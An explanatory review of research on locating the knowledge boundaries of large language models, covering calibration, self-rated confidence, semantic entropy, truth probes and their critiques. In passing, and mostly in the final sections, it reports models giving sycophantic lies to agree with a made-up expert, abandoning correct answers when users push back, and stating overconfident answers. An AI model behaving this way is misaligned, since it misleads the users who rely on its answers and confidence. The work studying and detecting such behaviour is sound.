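# Whether we can accurately identify the knowledge boundaries of large language models

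## The survey's question and what counts as knowing

The knowledge boundary of a large language model (LLM) separates the questions it has the knowledge to answer from those it doesn't. An LLM is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. This stage, called pretraining, stores many facts in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Other facts are stored only weakly or not at all. A model will often answer questions about those too, because text can be plausible without being true. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. If researchers could locate the boundary, a system could decline questions beyond it or look up the answers.

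In November 2023, Lei Huang of Harbin Institute of Technology, with colleagues there and at the technology company Huawei, published *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*. The survey closed with three open questions, the second of which was "Can We Accurately Capture LLM Knowledge Boundaries?" The other two were whether models can correct their own faulty reasoning without outside help and how to balance creativity against factual accuracy.

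The text under that heading is only two paragraphs long and covers two questions. The first is whether a model can tell when it lacks an answer. The survey cites tests of the probability a model gives to the right option in a multiple-choice question, as in the work of Kadavath and colleagues, and measures of how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. The second is whether researchers can read a model's beliefs from its internal computations. Burns and colleagues, and Azaria and Mitchell, had reported internal signals related to truth, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that these methods did not generalise well. The survey draws a conclusion only on the second question, describing whether anyone can effectively probe a model's internal beliefs as "ongoing, requiring further research".

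The two questions can have different answers. A model's stated doubts might track its errors well even if nobody could find the source of those doubts inside the network. A researcher might also detect from the network's internals that an answer is wrong when the model states it without expressing doubt.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) revised the survey in November 2024. They kept the two paragraphs almost word for word, under a new heading, and dropped the other two open questions. They also traced the boundary to models failing to memorise some of their training text, especially rare facts, and to that text lacking recent events and some copyrighted material. In one example, a model attributes the disease phenylketonuria to the haemoglobin gene, when the cause is mutations in the PAH gene.

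### The terms of measurement

Most tests of the knowledge boundary start from a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 assigned to an answer. The score may come from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the agreement among repeated answers, or the model's own statement of how sure it is. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Expected calibration error measures how far a model is from this. It is calculated by grouping answers by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by each group's share of the answers.

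Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers with 90% confidence, and four of them are right. It gives the other five with 60% confidence, and one is right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 40 percentage points. Each group holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.25.

The same ten answers also show how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Five right answers and five wrong ones make 25 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 16 of them, the two tie in 8, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 1. Counting a tie as half, the AUROC is 20/25, or 0.80. Relabeling the two groups 80% and 20% reduces the calibration error to zero without changing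 the AUROC. Good calibration alone does not locate a boundary. If all ten answers are given 50% confidence, calibration is again perfect, since half are right, but the AUROC drops to 0.5 because the confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones.

Activations, also called hidden states, are the numbers a model computes in its layers while it processes text. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property such as truth or familiarity from these activations. Researchers train it on labelled examples and test it on new ones. Abstention means declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". Users see this behaviour directly, but a model may abstain for reasons other than ignorance, such as an instruction to be cautious.

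### Why the boundary is hard to define

*Do Large Language Models Know When They Lack Knowledge?* (2026) argues that asking a model questions and marking its answers can misplace its knowledge boundary, because a wrong answer may come from a poor prompt or weak reasoning rather than missing knowledge. The team at Harbin Engineering University wanted questions that were surely beyond the boundary, so they wrote 502 about events of October to December 2024, such as who won Best Actor at the 59th Golden Bell Awards. These events came after the release or the training cutoff of the models they tested. This method works for recent events but does little for rare or half-learned facts, which are the harder cases.

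Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction among hallucinations in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*. Some hallucinations occur because the model's parameters do not contain the answer, and others occur even though they do. The team found that the second kind is common across models and datasets.

Another option is to examine the model's training data. According to *LUMOS* (2026), tests of outputs and activations rarely do this. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, did it for Pythia, whose training data is public. They searched that data for documents containing the answers to trivia questions and had a second LLM judge whether each document was sufficient to answer the question. An earlier method classed a question as unanswerable unless the model got it right every time. By the document test, 94.7% of the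 questions classed as unanswerable by that method were answerable.

That figure depends on counting a fact as known because it appeared in the training text. A model can be trained on a document and retain nothing usable from it. Huang and colleagues list this failure as one of the two sources of the boundary. The training data seems better suited to setting an upper limit on what a model could know, and outsiders cannot inspect it for most commercial models.

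*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the most formal treatment. For a piece of knowledge *k*, *Q* is the set of all question-and-answer pairs that express it, and *Q̂* is the smaller set that a tester has. The probability the model assigns to the right answer is *p*, and *ε* is a threshold. The survey uses these terms to define four types of knowledge.

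| Type | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-agnostic known | *p* > *ε* for every pair in *Q̂* | The model answers under every wording tried |
| Prompt-sensitive known | *p* > *ε* for some pair in *Q*, and *p* < *ε* for some pair in *Q̂* | Some wording works, but some wording tried fails |
| Model-specific unknown | *p* < *ε* for every pair in *Q* | People know the answer, but no wording gets it from this model |
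| Model-agnostic unknown | *Q* is empty | People do not know the answer either |

"The boundary" can mean three things. The outward boundary encloses what the model gets right under every wording tried. The parametric boundary also includes knowledge that only some wordings bring out, and the universal boundary includes everything people know. Li and colleagues note that most existing methods are meant to identify the outward boundary.

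The difficulty is in telling the second and third rows of the table apart. A fact counts as known once one wording succeeds, but no finite number of failures proves that every wording would fail. Trying more wordings also gives the model more chances to guess correctly, so a lucky guess could be counted as knowledge.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, sampling eight responses to each question. A fact counted as encoded if the model could supply it in more than half of the gradable responses after reading the original passage up to the point where the answer appeared. It counted as known only if the model correctly answered four questions about it, two wordings in each of two directions (where did Oasis play their first gig, and which band first played at the Boardwalk club). GPT-5 and Gemini-3 models encoded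 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26–34% directly, and 11–12% even when allowed to generate intermediate reasoning first. The same model's knowledge boundary can therefore include nearly all of these facts or only about seven in ten, depending on whether encoding or direct recall counts as knowing. Wikipedia is an easy case, and the gap may be different for more obscure material.

### Hidden knowledge

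All of these definitions judge a model by its answers or by its reading. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed one that also covers what a model encodes without expressing it. They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a question *q*, take every pair of one correct answer *a* and one plausible wrong answer *b*, and let *S* be some score computed from the model:

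*K*(*q*) = (number of pairs with *S*(*q*, *a*) > *S*(*q*, *b*)) / (number of pairs)

This is close to an AUROC computed within a single question. Full knowledge means *K* = 1, every correct answer above every wrong one.

The result then depends on which score is used as *S*. External scores use only the model's output probabilities: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, or the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe trained on the model's activations for other questions. The model has hidden knowledge in this sense if the probe ranks answers better than every external score by a statistically significant margin.

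The team tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they collected the model's default answer and 1,000 sampled ones, and added the reference answer if it had not come up. One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761. The candidates included two correct answers and four wrong ones, and pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gave eight pairs. Generation probability ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, the "True" test in five, and the probe in all eight.

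The internal score beat every external one in all 12 combinations of model and question type, with an average relative gap of 40%. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. More surprisingly, for an average of 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the answers perfectly even though none of the 1,000 samples was correct and the reference answer had a probability below 1%. These facts would fall outside the knowledge boundary in a test based on answers but inside it in a test based on activations.

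It is less clear how far the study justifies the word "knowledge". The probe is a separate classifier trained on labelled answers. The study also used only one wording per question, although the definition averages over all wordings. The result also depends on which wrong answers are compared. If "Volvo" and "BMW engines" had been the only candidates, all the scores would have been similar.

A probe can also outperform a model's answers because the model's cut-off between two verdicts is misplaced. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that this explained much of the gap when models judged whether logical conclusions were valid. Correcting the cut-off raised a small model's accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%. This result does not carry over directly to Gekhman and colleagues' work, because shifting every answer's score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged. But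 it does show that a model can give a wrong verdict even when its output probabilities are usable.

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, stopped using the term "knowing". A model that fails a question may pick the right answer from a list, or produce it after a rewording, but such recognition tests give conflicting results about which facts count as available. Any explanation of the gap between knowing and saying would therefore vary with the test used. They ask instead whether the first token of the right answer can be decoded from the middle layers, and whether the model's final step ranks that token first.

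Ruscio and Thompson compared three decoding methods on eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. A method succeeded if it scored the right token above the opening tokens of other answers of the same kind, such as other cities. The simplest method applies the model's own output step to earlier layers. It decoded the right token for 23–42% of the questions where the model selected something else. A trained probe did so for 27–31%, compared with 10–15% for a control probe trained on random labels. All three methods agreed on only 10–16% of these questions. Ruscio and Thompson therefore specify the method when they call an answer decodable, and they warn against treating the measure as a belief.

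They also tested what the model needs to select the right token by raising that token's support at the final step to the level typical of the model's successes. The model then selected it in 83–92% of the failures, whether or not the answer had been decodable earlier. Because they used the right answer to make the edit, this result cannot show that the model already had it. When the model continued generating from the corrected first token, the full answer was right in only 31–38% of cases.

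## Tests of a model's confidence in its answers

Much of the work on model confidence builds on two scores, P(True) and P(IK). P(True) is a model's estimate of the probability that an answer it has proposed is correct, and P(IK) is its estimate, made before answering, of the probability that it knows the answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested both scores at the AI company Anthropic on models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters.

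### P(True) and P(IK)

To compute P(True), the researchers sample an answer from the model, then show the model the question with that answer and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to (A). With few or no worked examples in the prompt, the scores were mostly near 50% and poorly calibrated. Twenty examples improved them. On short-answer tasks, showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped. When the largest model gave an answer a P(True) above 0.5, that answer was far more likely to be right than the model's answers in general. Models of every size had more trouble telling right from wrong among their own answers than among those of smaller models.

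P(IK) stands for the probability that "I know" the answer, and a model has to be trained to produce it. The team sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. If 20 were right, the team added 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know" to the training data. The team then added an extra output to the model and trained the whole model to predict these labels. P(IK) therefore estimates how often a sampled answer will be right, which can differ from whether the model knows the answer. For example, a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three times in four if it picks numbers at random.

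The team also tested P(IK) on tasks other than trivia. The table gives the AUROC for the largest model after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks together. Neither training set included the maths word problems.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing word at the end of a story (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
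| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

A high P(IK) might only mean that a question is easy for any model. To check this, the team compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. B's averages were 0.409 and 0.477, respectively. These gaps of 6 or 7 percentage points show that P(IK) contains some information about the particular model, but not much. A predictor built on B also forecast A's successes as well as one built on A, but a predictor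 built on A did not forecast B's successes as well as one built on B.

### Unanswerable questions and gaps in knowledge

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested whether models express uncertainty when a question has no definite answer. Their SelfAware dataset has 1,032 unanswerable questions, mostly from sites such as Quora, and 2,337 answerable ones. They counted a response as uncertain if part of it closely resembled a stock expression of doubt. They scored models with F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. GPT-4 scored 75.47% on a sample of 100 questions. Two human volunteers averaged 84.93%, also on 100 questions.

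These scores are weak evidence of where any one model's knowledge boundary lies. A typical unanswerable question is "What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?" Nobody knows the answer, so *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* would class the question as model-agnostic unknown. A model can recognise such a question from its wording, without any information about which facts it has stored. The scoring also penalises a model for saying "I don't know" to an answerable question when it doesn't have the answer. GPT-4 answered only 42.64% of the answerable questions correctly, but an "I don't know" to any of the others would have counted as a false alarm.

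*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes questions that have no clear answer from questions that a model is unable to answer. Its test, UA-Bench, has over 3,500 questions. For each one, the model must either answer, say that the question is ambiguous or incomplete, or say that the answer is beyond its ability. The unanswerable questions come from the SelfAware dataset and maths problems that lack a necessary fact. The answerable ones include olympiad mathematics and factual questions that would normally require a web search. An answerable question counts as beyond a model's ability if that model fails to answer it, so the boundary differs from model to model.

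On the knowledge questions, all 18 models were better at spotting flawed questions than at recognising their own limits. Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 of 72.0% for spotting flawed questions and 29.0% for recognising its limits. The small open model Qwen3-8B scored 69.8% and 4.0%, while Claude Sonnet 4's scores were closer together, at 74.2% and 67.4%. One question asked which joke an editor removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008. It has a definite answer, but models that couldn't answer it often labelled it vague.

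Models that reason at length before answering were often worse at recognising their own limits. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B was slightly more accurate on the maths problems than the standard version (80.0% against 78.9%), but its F1 score for recognising its own limits was zero, compared with 84.8% for the standard version. Ren and colleagues suggest that training for strong reasoning may lead a model to assume that a solution exists, so that it attributes its failures to the question.

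They also trained two small models on 5,000 maths problems, rewarding correct answers and correct labels. On the knowledge questions, F1 for recognising their own limits rose from 7.6% to 20.7% in one model and from 35.6% to 54.1% in the other, so some of the skill carried over from maths to factual questions. However, the scoring never counts a declined question as correctly answered, so a model seems to get credit for declining questions it could have answered. Models answered more of the knowledge questions correctly when the prompt gave them no option to decline.

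### Agreement among sampled answers

If a model lacks a stable answer to a question, it will often give different answers on different attempts. Semantic entropy measures this variation. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced the method, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested it more widely. It has three steps:

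1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if a language model judges that each implies the other.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups.

In the simplest version, *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, and the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

The cancer drug sotorasib targets a mutant protein called KRAS G12C, but Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that sometimes names KRAS G12D instead. If six of ten sampled answers were G12C, three were G12D and one was EGFR, another protein, the entropy of their meanings would be −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. It would be ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten answers had different meanings, and 0 if all ten meant G12C, however differently they were worded.

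It would also be 0 if all ten answers were G12D. The method compares the answers only with one another, so it cannot distinguish a repeated wrong answer from a repeated correct one. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They exclude errors that a model repeats, for example because it learned a common misconception from its training text.

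Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's final activations. The classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters and are now old. P(True) improved with model size in this study, so its disadvantage may be smaller in current models.

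A model can also vary its answers when it knows the correct one. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes replied "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier found that a simpler entropy measure became less informative on programming tasks as models grew, because larger models wrote many different programs that all worked.

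Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, use entropy to search for boundary questions automatically. One model writes questions for a smaller target model. After each answer, the system calculates an entropy *E* from the target's token probabilities and gives the question writer a reward:

*r* = |*E*(previous answer) − *E*(current answer)|

Wang and Lu describe this as rewarding a reduction in entropy, but the formula rewards a change in either direction. The reward is based on the idea that entropy changes sharply near the boundary. They classify a question as within the target's knowledge if the entropy is 40 or less, and beyond it if the entropy is 170 or more. Only about 20% of more than 2,000 responses had entropy between these thresholds.

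Another possible explanation for such a clean split is that the search separates short factual questions from open-ended ones more than known facts from unknown ones. In their examples, "What treaty ended the Russo-Persian War?" scored 26.63 and counted as within the boundary. "Are there limits to human creativity?" scored 211.29 and counted as beyond it, but that question has no settled answer for anyone. Longer answers may also raise the score. The entropy of a single token choice cannot exceed the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is about 10 for 32,000 tokens, so scores near 200 presumably add up over many tokens. A long answer would then score high even on a familiar subject.

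### Stated confidence in recent models

Token probabilities are often unavailable for commercial models, so many recent studies ask the model to state its confidence in an answer as a percentage. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models this way, including GPT-o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on hard material, such as logic problems from the law school admission test, and most were underconfident on easy science questions.

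The team had models guess a person's age at death and state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the correct age, which varied the difficulty while keeping the task the same. US life tables gave the true chance. For the one-year range, the models stated a 34.2% chance on average, while the true figure was 9.6%. Reasoning models had a much lower calibration error on this task (0.037) than ordinary chat models (0.150).

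ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some had answers that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and random guessing among four options with 25% confidence gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

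Five models had worse Brier scores than the guessing baseline. This alone does not prove poor calibration, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0.25. No perfectly calibrated model can score worse than 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367 does show poor calibration. On the questions about unknowable details, models tended to state 25% confidence, which suggests that they can at least recognise some questions they can only guess at.

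Results for newer models vary by developer. According to *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated 90–100% confidence in nearly all its answers. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98%, but about 82% of them were right. Confidence that barely varies gives users little help in deciding which answers to check. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spread its confidence more widely and was close to calibrated on clean material, though mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

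Two studies asked models for a judgement before they attempted the task, as P(IK) does. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models 490 maths problems and let them choose whether to solve or delegate each one. Every model chose to solve more problems than it got right, and some delegated almost nothing.

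### Ranking answers and setting a cut-off

A system can use confidence scores to rank answers by risk, then check or withhold the least certain ones first. This can work even when the scores are wrong. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025), models gave poorly calibrated probabilities for individual cases, but on many tasks their more extreme estimates were more accurate.

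A knowledge boundary also needs a cut-off that separates known from unknown, and the evidence suggests that no single cut-off works for all subjects. A model trained to estimate P(IK) on trivia alone gave low values for nearly every LAMBADA question, so a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected many that it could answer. The most useful kind of self-rating also depends on the task. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) collected several kinds from 12 models on 38 tasks. Ratings of the effort required best predicted failure on reasoning tasks, while ratings of ability and confidence worked best on recall tasks. A developer would therefore need to set a cut-off for each use and test it on questions with known answers.

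Changes to the prompt can affect both a model's calibration and its answers. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration fell considerably. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to state higher confidence when it was right, but it was extremely prone to abandon its answers when the user contradicted them.

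## Tests of a model's internal activations

Researchers have also tried to measure a model's knowledge more directly by probing its activations, which might contain information about what is true even when the model's answer is wrong.

### Early methods

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network to predict whether a statement was true from a language model's activations at the statement's last token. They used 6,084 labelled statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. To test whether the classifier generalized to new topics, they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy reached 83% for the best layer of Llama 2-7b and 71% for the best layer of OPT-6.7b, two open models with about 7 billion parameters each. Accuracy varied a lot by topic.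 For the same Llama layer, it was 92% on cities and 69% on chemical elements.

This approach only works where people can already label the statements correctly. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had introduced a method that needs no labels, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, and has three steps:

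1. Write each yes-or-no question out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". For example, "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's activations for both versions. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. This normalisation should remove the effect of the words "Yes" and "No" themselves, leaving the difference between a true statement and a false one.
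3. Train a probe to turn the activations into two probabilities, *p*⁺ that the "Yes" version is true and *p*⁻ that the "No" version is true.

The probe learns by minimising this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second when one of them is 0. If the probe outputs 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it outputs 0.5 and 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.5² = 0.25. Without the second term, a probe could get a loss of zero by always outputting 0.5.

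Across five older models, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own output probabilities, corrected for favouring one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This cut the accuracy of one model's outputs from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%. Most of the tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, supply the relevant text in the prompt, so the results provide little evidence about which facts a model has stored.

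A probe may also find information that the model never uses. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tested for this by changing the activations and observing the answers. They worked with attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. For each head in LLaMA-7B, they trained a probe to separate true from false answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The probe on the best head was 83.3% accurate. As the model generated each token, they then shifted the outputs of the 48 best heads in the direction from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones.

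The main TruthfulQA score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model cannot do well by refusing to comment. The intervention raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions. The share of truthful answers rose from 32.7% to 66.6%, and very little of this gain came from uninformative replies.

The loss of informative answers was greater in Vicuna, another model built on LLaMA. Its truthful answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the combined score only reached 74.0%, which implies that the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. Stronger shifts produced more replies of "I have no comment" and made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text. The intervention needed almost no extra computation, but on the original LLaMA-7B it scored lower than a prompt with worked examples (43.5%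 against 49.5%).

### Objections to truth probes

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the methods of Azaria and Mitchell and of Burns and colleagues on LLaMA-30B and tested them on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Classifiers trained on other topics scored 81–83% on the original scientific statements but only 37–41% on the negated ones. Guessing would give about 50%, so the classifiers seem to have partly ignored the "not". Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 53–60%.

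CCS did no better. Its probes reached a very low loss, but their accuracy was only between 50% and 57%. The minimum possible is 50%, because accuracy is calculated using whichever labelling of the two sides scores higher. In two of the three layers tested, the probes had mostly learned to detect negation. At the last layer, they gave sentences without a negation an average probability of 0.968 and sentences with one 0.035, whether or not they were true. These outputs sum to almost exactly 1, as the loss requires.

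Levinstein and Herrmann argue that better data would not fully solve the problem. A probe trained on labels can learn any property that matches truth in the training set, such as "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online". Removing every such overlap would require labelled statements that are obscure or disputed, which people cannot label reliably. Requiring the probabilities of a statement and its negation to sum to 1 does not single out truth either, because the probability that a statement is true and commonly believed and the probability that it is false or not commonly believed also sum to 1.

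Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved a more general version of this point for CCS. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as having an even number of letters, a probe has zero loss if it outputs *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 for questions with the property and the reverse for all others. The proof shows that such probes can exist, but not that training will find them. The probe that training finds depends partly on which features stand out in the activations.

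The team, at Google DeepMind and Google Research, therefore ran experiments, mainly on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and in many runs the probe predicted the added word perfectly. In a more realistic test, the prompt described Alice as an expert on reviews and gave her a randomly chosen opinion. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. A model that has learned from internet text probably represents the beliefs of many people, and each person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. However, the team acknowledged a simpler explanation, that the probe may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

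Probes trained with labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the results are evidence mainly against methods without labels. The clearest evidence against labelled probes comes from tests on a model's own mistakes. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, closely reproduced Azaria and Mitchell's results but noted that many of the false statements were absurd, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". For a harder test, they sampled ten answers to each of a set of trivia questions and kept the questions that the model got right about half the time. The probes' average accuracy dropped to between 55% and 59%, even though they had been trained on the same kind of material. The team made the task especially hard by selecting questions that the model answers inconsistently, but these are also the questions closest to the knowledge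 boundary.

### Errors from familiar associations

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that such failures occur because activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something about the subject of a question, and a model can do this and still answer incorrectly.

Their main example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears alongside Chicago in training text. A model may therefore complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", although he was born in Honolulu. The team contrasts this with the prompt "Barack Obama studied in the city of", for which they treat "Chicago" as correct. Obama taught in Chicago and went to university elsewhere, but a prompt about where he taught would still show that the same association can produce both right and wrong answers. A model that has no information about someone named Brenda Johnston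 might instead guess that she was born in Portland, and this guess depends little on her name.

The team calls errors like the Chicago one associated hallucinations and errors like the Portland one unassociated hallucinations. To tell the two apart, they blocked attention from later tokens to the subject's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. A large change means that the answer depended on the name. They counted an error as associated if its change was larger than the average for correct answers.

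They applied this test to 12,293 fill-in prompts built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. Associated errors made up 16% of all errors, but they were more common for well-known subjects. For the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, 52% of answers were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. For the least viewed, 94% of answers were unassociated errors. Associated errors would therefore make up more than 16% of the errors seen by users who ask mostly about famous people and places.

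Associated errors looked much like correct answers inside the model. The activations for the subject's name were about equally strong in both cases, and a similar amount of information passed from the name to the end of the prompt. By layer 25, the activations at the last token varied widely between prompts for both groups. They varied less for unassociated errors, apparently because the model had added little that was specific to the subject.

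The team then tested how well five signals separated each kind of error from correct answers. Three were probes on activations. The other two, the probability of the answer and the subject's Wikipedia page views, don't require access to activations. For each kind of error, the team trained on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of that kind. The table gives the AUROC on new examples.

| Signal | LLaMA, unassociated | LLaMA, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
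|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

On LLaMA, the AUROC was 0.86–0.93 for unassociated errors and 0.48–0.69 for associated ones. Page views did nearly as well as some of the probes on unassociated errors, even though they contain no information about the model. Much of what a probe detects in these cases may be that the subject is obscure.

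Refusal training had similar limits. The team trained LLaMA to decline 1,000 prompts on which it had made unassociated errors and to keep answering 1,000 that it had answered correctly. On new prompts, it declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, 28% of those that had led to associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. When the team trained it on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new prompts that had led to such errors.

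Part of the contrast comes from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They grouped them by how much the answer depended on the subject's name, so attention to the name would be expected to differ between the two groups. They acknowledge this, and they also altered the activations for the name and for the last token. Both changes affected associated errors about as much as correct answers. Sorting errors this way also removes one cue that could distinguish associated errors from correct answers. But a probe that detected truth itself would not have relied on that cue, and the probes were trained on 1,000 labelled associated errors. The study covers only short factual completions and two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

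### How general a truth direction is

A linear probe scores a model's activations along one direction, and steering shifts them along such a direction. If probes fail on new material, the model may have no general truth direction, or the probe may have missed it. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that models contain some truth directions that work across many subjects and others that work for only one.

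One team trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five types of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. Probes trained on one type generally worked well on the others, but they failed on sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To collect these lies, the team asked the model science and maths questions, then asked again with a made-up biography of an expert who preferred another answer. If the model switched to that answer, the team counted it as a lie. Some of these answers may not be lies, since the model might have had a reason to defer to someone with a doctorate in the subject.

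Probes also failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, which made a false statement the expected one. But a single probe trained on all the material performed about as well on each type as the best specialised probe. A single direction can therefore cover all these cases, even though training on one type doesn't find it.

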